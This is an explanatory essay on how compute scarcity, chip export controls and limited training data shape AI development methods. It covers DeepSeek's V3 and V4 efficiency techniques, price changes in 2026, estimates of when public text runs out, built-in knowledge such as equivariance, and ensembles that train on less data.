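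OpenAI has argued that growth pays for itself, because stronger models attract more customers, whose payments buy more compute. Its charts show both compute and revenue roughly tripling every year. Ord replied that revenue growth was more likely to be driving compute growth. If compute were driving revenue, the two would have to be almost exactly proportional, which he found implausible given the poor returns shown by scaling laws. If he is right, cheaper chips are an important part of the cycle. When a dollar buys 49 percent more compute each year, OpenAI can triple its compute annually by doubling its spending, but with flat prices it would have to triple its spending.

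## What have developers done when computing power was scarce?

If cheaper computing leads developers toward general methods, a shortage should give them a reason to move away from those methods. Developers short of compute can put human knowledge into their systems, so that the machine has less to work out, or they can keep the general method and find ways to run it on less compute. Either choice saves compute, so the theory of induced innovation doesn't predict which one they will make. Chinese laboratories have worked under US chip controls for several years, and developers in many countries faced higher computing prices in 2026. According to published accounts, developers in both cases kept the general method and tried to reduce the compute it needed.

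### Chips with slower connections

US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with the rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the connections between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. Nvidia also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, but neural networks hardly use it, so an H800 could do the calculations for training about as fast as an H100. It took longer to pass the results to other chips. Engineers have to spread a model as large as V3 over many chips, so slow connections can leave processors waiting.

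DeepSeek also had few chips. Its engineers designed a network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over two thousand, because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". Limiting the number of chips a company can get has much the same effect as raising their price. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800, but if it could not get as many chips as it wanted at that price, saving an hour of GPU time was worth more than $2 to the company. Economists call this higher value the shadow price, and nobody has measured it for DeepSeek. These constraints may not fully explain the small cluster, since Zhao and colleagues count two much larger Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, among those with tens or even hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

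### How DeepSeek trained V3

One method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compresses the information that attention uses. While a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating it. The chip reads this cache for each new token, and in a long conversation it can spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. V3 learns to compress each token's entry into a much shorter list of numbers and to expand it again for the calculation. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

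V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, and each token passes through eight of them, plus one that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the large Llama. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Other developers had discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raised those of underused ones.

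Most of V3's training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. With so few bits, one unusually large number can make the others in its group lose nearly all their precision, so the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision while adding up results, so they regularly moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. They kept the most sensitive operations, including attention, in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

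The last method dealt with the slow connections. Because a token's experts sit on different chips, V3's training would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets each chip calculate for one batch of data while it sends and receives results for another. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data and programmed them with low-level instructions. They also changed the model to suit the network. Connections within a server were about three times as fast as those between servers, so they limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers that held them.

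The engineers also saved computing power on experiments. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing every technique on a full-size model would have cost too much, so they tried each one on small models, made a few adjustments at a larger scale and then did one complete training run. Under Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate, additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments, which would leave little scope for such savings.

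### What the $5.576 million covers

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went to the main training run. The rest was used to train the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. The main run lasted about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

DeepSeek's engineers state that the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is also a hypothetical rental cost, not what the company paid for its hardware. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million at Epoch AI's estimated 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100, though an H800 may have had a different price. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, describes the claim as $5.6 million "worth of processors", which confuses the rental cost with the purchase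 price.

DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like V3, close to that figure, and concludes that DeepSeek's training still followed the earlier scaling laws. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek saved compute by using a small part of a large model for each token. A model that took as much calculation per token as the large Llama would have needed nearly ten times as much compute to train on the same text, a difference equal to almost six years of hardware progress at 49 percent a year.

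### Larger models in 2026

DeepSeek used its savings to train bigger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the models it previewed in April 2026, describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and a Flash version with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, against 14.8 trillion for V3. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute. On that measure, V4-Pro used about three times as much as V3. The releases were 16 months apart, so DeepSeek's training compute grew about 2.3-fold a year, compared with 4.17-fold for the largest models in the world. By this estimate, DeepSeek kept scaling up, but more slowly than its richest competitors.

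DeepSeek's V4 needs much less compute to read long texts than its predecessor, V3.2. In alternate layers of V4-Pro, the model merges every four tokens into one entry and uses only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. In the others, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. It also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a million-token text, V4-Pro does 27 percent as much calculation per token as V3.2 and needs 10 percent as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. V4-Flash has about a third of V3.2's active parameters and scored higher on most of DeepSeek's own tests, but lower on several, including one of coding and one of mathematics.

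In V4, DeepSeek removed the rule that limited each token to experts on four servers, and redesigned how it divided work among chips to keep training efficient. This closely matches Chung's advice to add structure when compute is short and remove it later. The structure here came from knowledge of the network between servers, not knowledge of language.

The shortage still seems to have held DeepSeek back. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months on reasoning tests. The size of the shortage is in dispute. Gordon reports that US officials and companies accuse DeepSeek of using smuggled Nvidia chips and of training on the answers of American models, which would mean that it benefited from other companies' compute. On the day of V4's release, China's foreign ministry called the latest US accusations of copying groundless. If the accusations are true, DeepSeek's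 results are weaker evidence of what a laboratory can do with few chips.

### Chinese manufacturers after 2007

A study of an earlier US rule gives a better controlled test of whether export restrictions lead companies to invent more. In 2007, the US restricted sales to China of some products with both civilian and military uses. The draft list had 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese manufacturers that had imported controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported only products in the dropped categories. If both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, the gap that opened between them after 2007 measures its effect.

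The affected companies' imports of controlled products fell by 55 percent in value, counting all countries of origin, so they did not fully replace American suppliers with others. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent. The patent result is more reliable than the research spending result, because when Liu and colleagues compared only companies that had been similar in size, productivity and past research, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The officials had also chosen which products to drop, partly by their military importance and partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

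This is only indirect evidence about AI methods. A company's patent count can rise whether its inventions use less of the missing product, replace it or have nothing to do with it. Patents on unrelated subjects rose by 41.6 percent, so much of the new work went beyond replacing imports. The companies were also manufacturers, and the data include nothing comparable to a choice between learned and hand-built software.

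The closest parallel is with chipmaking. Chinese suppliers that sold controlled products to the affected manufacturers increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361 percent, but the base was so low that this meant only 0.07 more applications per company each year. Huawei's Ascend processors, which Gordon says DeepSeek used to train V4, are a similar attempt to replace a restricted product with a domestic one. The V4 technical report makes the narrower claim that DeepSeek's engineers tested a faster program for running experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If companies like Huawei succeed, the controls will eventually make computing less scarce in China, and developers there will have less reason to economize.

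### How companies responded to higher prices in 2026

When chip rents rose in 2026, AI companies first raised prices and restricted use. By April, according to Gordon, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited how often customers could use their models, and Chinese developers had raised prices and withdrawn unlimited subscriptions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies were raising their prices for access to models by as much as 463 percent. The typical increase may have been much smaller.

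DeepSeek cut its prices and later raised them. It launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, about 12 times the price of V4-Flash, and blamed the price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Geo News, 2026). It expected the price to fall sharply later in the year, once Huawei was shipping its new Ascend 950 systems in large numbers. In May, DeepSeek made a temporary 75 percent discount permanent, while other companies were raising their prices. On 13 August, DeepSeek (2026) announced higher prices, with separate peak and off-peak rates. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the figures in yuan.

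| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Before August's change | Peak hours | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the system has already stored | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New input | 3 | 9 | 4.50 |
| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.50 |

The headline increase of 1,100 percent applies only to stored input at peak hours. It matters most for agents, which reread the same long record at every step. A step that reads 100,000 stored tokens and 1,000 new ones, and writes 1,000, used to cost 0.0115 yuan and now costs 0.066 at peak hours, nearly six times as much. For output, the 75 percent discount implies a launch price of 24 yuan. The new peak price is only an eighth above that, and the off-peak price is well below it.

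Peak pricing makes sense when a company can't quickly add chips, because it encourages customers to move work to hours when the machines would otherwise be idle. In its notice, DeepSeek mentions that customers can move work this way but does not attribute the price increase to a shortage. The increase came three months after a deep discount, so DeepSeek could equally have been trying to earn more from a popular product.

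DeepSeek also offers customers ways to use less compute. V4-Flash is a small model for work that doesn't need the large one, and customers can choose how long either model reasons before it answers. The company stores compressed records of earlier requests on disk to avoid processing the same text again, and it stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory. But DeepSeek must have settled most of V4's design before the steepest price increases, so these features are not a response to them. Companies can change a price in a day, but new ways of building models take much longer to develop, so the 2026 increases have had little time to affect developers' methods.

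### Would they have done it anyway?

Much of what DeepSeek did would have been worthwhile even with plentiful chips, since a laboratory with 100,000 of them would also like to train a model with a tenth of the calculation. It belongs with Hicks's inventions that would have been profitable at the old prices too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on Patel's podcast that the best researchers, "because they are limited in compute, also come up with extremely smart algorithms". His company would like to sell more chips in China, so he has a reason to argue that export controls encourage Chinese progress.

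Companies with far more chips use many of the same techniques. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts models years before V3, and OpenAI used the design for gpt-oss, its open model of 2025. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training when DeepSeek began, although Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used it. DeepSeek also borrowed from richer laboratories, and its engineers credit OpenAI with two of the methods V4 uses to keep its calculations stable. Barnett found that many innovations took only a few chips to develop, which also suggests that developers can come up with such ideas whether they have few chips or many.

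Scarcity may still have affected when laboratories adopted these techniques. Meta built Llama 3.1 without a mixture of experts in 2024 and used one in Llama 4 a year later, after DeepSeek had already released two models that used one. But one company's timing is weak evidence, since Meta could have had other reasons to prefer a simpler design. The evidence that scarcity was the cause is strongest for the communication schedule and the four-server rule. Zhao and colleagues say they designed both around the H800's limits, and a laboratory with faster connections would have gained less from them.

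### Did anyone go back to hand-built knowledge?

None of these developers replaced learning with rules about language, mathematics or programming. In some respects, DeepSeek reduced the human contribution. For tasks that a program can't check, developers have usually paid people to rate large numbers of answers. During V4's training, the model itself rated answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek needed only a small set of human ratings.

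DeepSeek put a great deal of human knowledge into the software underneath the model. Its engineers scheduled communication by hand, and for V4 they built a general-purpose logic solver, a classic symbolic program, into the tool that turns their code into instructions for the chip. The solver proves facts about the code that let the tool make the code run faster. This supports Brooks's point that human ingenuity moves elsewhere when learning takes over a task. It is also consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about knowledge of the task. Knowledge of a chip helps with every task the model can do, so it is more like a general method than knowledge of chess is.

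The evidence is biased, because a company that gave up on a learned system and hired programmers to write rules would be unlikely to publish a technical report about it. The shortages were also too mild to test the theory fully. Higher prices should revive engineered methods only where the general method was just slightly cheaper than the engineered one when the shortage began, and a laboratory that sells a language model is unlikely to be such a case.

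## Does built-in knowledge regain its value when data runs out?

DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train with fewer chips, but they used more than twice as much text for V4-Pro as for V3. Cheaper chips don't increase the amount of text people have written, so a developer could one day have more compute every year but nothing new to train on. Built-in knowledge should be most useful then, because it can replace examples as well as computation.

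### When does the text run out?

Training a standard transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so C = 6ND, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The scaling law behind DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe has a separate term for model size and for data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, E is its unavoidable part, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If D stays the same, a developer can make the first term as small as they like by building a larger model, but the second term doesn't change. Under the Chinchilla recipe, training compute that grows 4.17-fold a year requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the web's growth at only about 3 percent a year.

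Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40 percent of the roughly 510 trillion tokens in Google's index was good enough for training, then multiplied the result by three to five because a model keeps learning for a while from rereading the same text. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock around 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

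The date depends more on how fast training sets grow than on the size of the stock, since ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer. That growth may have slowed. The 2024 trend implies training sets of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, and V4-Pro used a little over half of that. The leading American companies may use more, but they don't publish figures. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training a model on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as the largest runs today. If training compute keeps growing 4.17-fold a year, developers will reach that level in early 2031.

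Some people in the industry think the text has already run out. Elon Musk has claimed that developers have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disagrees, noting that developers built almost all of their models from the public web, which leaves out everything people keep private. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thought that text might be short for models trained with 2026 compute and probably would be with the compute of 2028 to 2030. But the commenter added that published research on using text efficiently had almost always assumed unlimited data, so nobody knew how much a few years of deliberate effort could achieve.

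### What is an assumption worth?

Suppose engineers want a robot to know how hard to push a crate in each of 12 directions, and each trial push measures the force with some random error. With no assumption, the robot has to estimate 12 separate numbers. If the engineers build in the assumption that the force is the same in every direction, every trial helps estimate a single number, so the robot needs only a twelfth as many trials for the same accuracy.

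Suppose the floor has a slight grain, so that the true forces typically differ from their average by 1 newton and the assumption is slightly wrong. After n trials, the average squared error is 12 × 36/n without the assumption, 36/n with it if it is right, and 36/n + 1 with it if it is slightly wrong. The table gives the square root of each, which is the typical error in newtons.

| Trials | No assumption | Correct assumption | Slightly wrong assumption |
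|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 120 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| 12,000 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The slightly wrong assumption is much better than none until about 400 trials. After that the robot would do better without it, and no amount of data brings the error with this assumption below 1 newton. This is the leveling off that Sutton describes. The correct assumption is never worse than none, but its advantage shrinks from more than 4 newtons to about a seventh of a newton, so it matters less and less in practice.

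The engineers can avoid the ceiling by giving the robot the assumption as a starting guess that later trials can correct. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) analyzes learners of this kind, such as a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilizers work. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can combine them in one trial and learn about both. If he doesn't, he has to treat them as unrelated. Davies and Sankar define the value of the concept as how much more uncertainty his trials remove when he has it. They prove that this value is higher when a few concepts explain most of what he wants to know, and that as the number of trials grows, it rises, then falls, and finally vanishes.

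The next table applies their model to invented numbers. Each fertilizer's effect has a variance of 1, the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, and chance differences between harvests have a variance of 10.

| Trials | Uncertainty removed, with the concept | Uncertainty removed, without it | Value of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 9 points |
| 10 | 58% | 33% | 25 points |
| 100 | 87% | 83% | 4 points |
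| 1,000 | 98.1% | 98.0% | less than 0.1 point |

At first, each extra trial increases the benefit of knowing where to look, but the benefit later shrinks as both farmers come to know nearly everything. The concept can also replace data, since the farmer without it needs about 27 trials to learn as much as the other learns from 10. In a field experiment in Uganda guided by this theory, farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than those who received only data.

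The model's conditions are more favorable to built-in knowledge than those in most of AI. The farmer's concept is always true, so he never runs into the ceiling in the crate example. He also uses it to design better trials, whereas a developer who trains on web pages mostly takes whatever people have written. But in the model, concepts lose their value only if the data keeps growing, so a data shortage should matter. The price of computing doesn't appear in the model.

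### Does symmetry help when compute is plentiful?

Some assumptions about physics are exactly right. For example, if someone rotates a whole scene, the objects in it move in the same way, only rotated. Engineers can design a network so that rotating its input always rotates its output, a property called equivariance. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared such a network with a standard transformer at predicting how simulated solid objects would move as they fell and collided, using between 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP of training compute.

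The equivariant network had about half the error of the standard transformer at every compute budget. On the fitted curves, the standard transformer needs roughly 13 times as much compute to match it, equivalent to about six and a half years of hardware progress at 49 percent a year. But this comparison uses calculated FLOP, and two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The equivariant network's program was less efficient, which could cancel much of its advantage.

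The equivariant transformer's advantage might also shrink with scale. The fitted laws are 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, so the standard network improves slightly faster as compute C grows. Taken literally, the curves meet at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 million times the compute of the largest experiment. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves might never meet, and Brehmer and colleagues regard the two exponents as consistent with each other.

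The gap between the standard transformer and the equivariant network depended more on data than on compute. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the researchers cut the number of distinct training tokens from 200 billion to 2 million, and the standard transformer fell much further behind. It caught up when they trained it for thousands of passes on randomly rotated copies of the same examples, a technique called data augmentation. So with augmentation and enough repetition, a plain network can learn the symmetry from a small dataset. This still required people who knew that rotation makes no difference, and they put that knowledge into the data instead of the network, much as Brooks said engineers do.

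Augmentation also shows what happens when the assumption is only roughly right. In *How much data are augmentations worth?* (2022), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained image classifiers on small color pictures and calculated how many extra real pictures each kind of augmentation was worth. A varied set of distortions, including changes of color and shape, was worth about 100,000 extra pictures to a model that had 50,000. Its value fell quickly as the number of real pictures grew, because the distorted pictures didn't look quite like real ones. Mirror images were worth less at first but kept helping up to about 350,000 pictures, according to the fitted curves.

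On blurred or otherwise damaged pictures, however, the strong distortions helped the classifiers more than any number of additional clean pictures. A model can't learn about conditions that never appear in its training data, so built-in knowledge of those conditions can stay valuable even when that data is abundant.

### Proteins: from built-in geometry to plain transformers

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case in which scientists had little data and a lot of knowledge. Biologists had determined only about 170,000 structures by experiment when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the program that came close to experimental accuracy in 2020. Its designers built a lot of this knowledge into the network. One part updated the estimated distances between amino acids three at a time, because the sides of a triangle constrain one another. Another part placed each amino acid in space using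 calculations that didn't depend on how the whole protein was rotated.

In AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, DeepMind dropped the rotation-respecting part but kept the triangle updates. The new program starts from randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into position, and it learns about rotation from rotated examples. This made it easier to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules as well as proteins. But the change also made the program prone to predicting structure in regions of a protein that have none, so the team trained it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold. On one test, 4.4 percent of its predictions contained molecules that were mirror images of the correct ones, an error that built-in chemistry could have ruled out.

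Researchers at Apple removed those too. Their *SimpleFold*, published in September 2025, uses ordinary transformer layers and has up to 3 billion parameters. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on standard tests but did not generally beat it. This history fits Chung's advice to add structure and later remove it, but it isn't a straightforward win for general methods. Apple trained the largest version on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predictions by other programs, chiefly AlphaFold 2. The plainer model had enough data only after the engineered one had turned 170,000 measured structures into millions of usable examples. SimpleFold also takes its input from a separate model that had learned from the sequences of many millions of proteins. The built-in geometry was replaced mostly by more data, and much of that data came from a model that had the geometry built in.

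### The 100,000-year gap in robotics

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* that they face a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text that trains a large language model. The figure is plausible, since someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 16 trillion tokens in that time, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3.

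Goldberg found each of the usual shortcuts for getting robot training data lacking. Simulation has worked well for walking and acrobatics but poorly for handling objects. Videos of people don't record the exact movements and forces that a robot needs. People can steer robots by remote control, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. He proposed using conventional engineering, such as explicit models of geometry and physics, to make robots reliable enough to sell, and then collecting data while they work. His examples were Waymo's self-driving cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded.

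Built-in knowledge has a more modest role here than it first appears, because the engineering is needed only until a learned system has enough data to take over, as AlphaFold 2 did for proteins. Goldberg's critics doubt that the wait has to be long. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of robots and people handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take nearly 1,700 more years, but if the rate doubled every year it would take about ten.

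Robots may also need fewer hours of data than a language model needs of reading. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, yet has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the raw amount overstates what the child learns. Still, the child learns to pick up a cup, and nobody knows how much of that ability comes from assumptions that evolution built in.

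### Replacing text with compute

Language offers the clearest evidence against the idea that scarce data revives built-in knowledge. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, with as much compute as they could use. At first they followed the normal practice of training on the text repeatedly and making the model larger, but both stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it had begun to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

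They then changed the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training to discourage memorizing. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, even at 140 times the size the Chinchilla recipe would suggest for so little text. The loss followed the formula 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way.

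An ensemble did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of just three models, with 300 million parameters each, beat the theoretical limit for a single model. One explanation is that there are several ways to predict the same word, and each model happens to learn a different one.

The researchers expressed these gains as the amount of text the usual method would need to reach the same loss. Their headline figure is 5.17 times as much, but it assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual method trained on 3.75 times as much text. Their fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more data, but their tests went up to only 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of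 what DeepSeek used for V3.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. To avoid most of that, the researchers had eight small models write new text and trained one small model on a mixture of that and the original text. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

Kim and colleagues' most striking claim concerns mathematics. They continued training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with another team's method. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. But they had improved the training settings for the small dataset and kept the other team's settings for the large one. Smaller batches alone had raised the average of the model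 trained on the small dataset from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Part of the saving therefore comes from better tuning, which would probably have helped the larger run too. The abstract of the paper's conference version omits the claim.

In 2026 the research group Q Labs turned the same question into a public contest in which entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute. On 19 March, its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. The group reached this tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks, partly by running some of the network's middle layers several times for each token, starting halfway through training. Q Labs said it had found this arrangement by trial and had not yet worked out the theory.

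In *q0* (June 2026), Mandal, Berman and colleagues reduced the compute needed for such results. They saved a copy of a model every two passes through the text, raised the learning rate to push the model toward a different solution, and trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before. They then combined up to 128 copies, giving more weight to the more useful ones. This matched an ensemble of eight separately trained models in 56 passes instead of 256. With 960 passes, they estimated that the gain over the standard model was equivalent to training it on 12.9 times as much data.

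The gains take far more compute. Training a model with 1.8 billion parameters for 256 passes over 100 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model of the size that Chinchilla recommends for a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^17. Saving nine tenths of the text took roughly 900 times as much compute, or about 200 times with the newer method. Both ratios are too high if the standard model in the contest was larger than Chinchilla recommends. A developer whose compute grows only through hardware progress, at 49 percent a year, would wait 13 years for a 200-fold increase. The returns also diminish quickly, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data saving only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

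Mandal and colleagues checked that the lower loss carried over to three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 64.4 percent for the separately trained ensemble to 66.0 percent for their best version. The standard errors on the individual tests were about 1 percentage point, so part of the improvement could be luck. They nevertheless convert it into a 16-fold data saving, which makes it sound more precise than it is.

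Even with these reservations, the results count heavily against a revival of engineered methods in language. The researchers got all their gains without building assumptions about grammar, meaning or any other part of language into their models. Scarce data did make assumptions about learning more valuable. Weight decay, for example, is an inductive bias, but it works equally well for images or proteins.

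The shortage is also less urgent if the savings hold at full scale, which no one has tested. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold saving would delay the shortage by 2.6 years. The actual delay would be shorter, because the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues of when text runs out already allows for training on the same text more than once.

### Data that machines make themselves

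Sutton's answer to the data shortage is for a learner to produce its own data by acting. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argued for this in an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They wrote that developers had used, or soon would have used, most high-quality human-written text, and that learning by imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants had nine hours for all six.

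In his interview with Patel that September, Sutton argued explicitly that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world after an action. He said they also have no goal, so they get no feedback on whether an answer was right. He doubted that they could keep learning without that feedback once people started using them.

By then, developers had begun to give language models limited goals. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a version of V3 that learned to reason by trying mathematics and programming problems and earning a reward when a program confirmed the answer. It saw no human-written solutions during this stage. Its score on a US high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. This shows that a model can improve a great deal without more human text, but not that it can do without such text altogether, since V3 had already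 learned from trillions of tokens of it.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability this kind of practice creates. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that, given many tries at each problem, the original model solved at least as many problems as the reinforcement-trained one. This suggests that practice mostly makes a model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia replied the same year that much longer practice let a model solve problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Both teams used small models by current standards.

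Practice also needs problems to solve and a way to check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the hope that AI systems will soon create this material themselves, including whole learning environments for their successors. People still do much of this work. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, claims that laboratories are on course to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. If much of that money goes to experts who write problems, demonstrate tasks and judge answers, data, like hand-built systems, won't get cheaper as chips do.

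Experience takes much longer to gather in some fields than in others. AlphaProof can check proofs as fast as its computers allow, so cheaper computing gives it more experience. The same is true of chess and much programming. But a robot learning to pick up a cup needs several seconds for each attempt, and a drug trial takes months, however cheap computing becomes. In those fields, built-in knowledge that reduces the number of trials will keep its value until someone builds a simulation accurate enough to replace the trials.

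## Why does careful engineering persist where running a model must be cheap?

The ensembles that Kim and colleagues used in place of more text are expensive to run, and the crossover formula leaves out the cost of running a model. A developer pays once to train a model, just as it would pay once to write a hand-built system, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Engineering that makes each answer slightly cheaper can therefore be worth a great deal, even in fields where general methods became standard long ago.

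### How many uses pay for the engineering?

Engineering that costs E once and saves s on every query pays for itself after E/s queries. If the work costs $500,000 and saves $0.0001 a query, it breaks even at 5 billion queries. A service that answers 100 million queries a day reaches that number in 50 days, while one that answers 100,000 a day would need 137 years. The work therefore makes sense mainly for companies with very many users, or for suppliers that serve many smaller companies.

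This assumes that s stays the same. If the engineering cuts the cost of a query by a fixed percentage, s shrinks as running the model gets cheaper. If s falls continuously at rate g while people send q queries a year, the total saving after t years is s·q·(1 − e^(−gt))/g, which never exceeds s·q/g. So the engineering pays for itself only if q is greater than gE/s. If running costs fall tenfold a year, g is ln(10), or 2.3, and the service in the example needs at least 11.5 billion queries a year. If they fall only as fast as hardware improves, at 49 percent a year, 2 billion are enough. But if the number of queries rises as fast as the cost of each one falls, the yearly saving stays the same.

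### What a given quality costs now

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast these costs fall. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation for each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂·t

Here t is time, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price for the same score. For the models with the best combinations of price and score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on problems in the style of a US mathematics contest. The estimate for a programming test was 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 data points and is too uncertain to rule out a rise in prices. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

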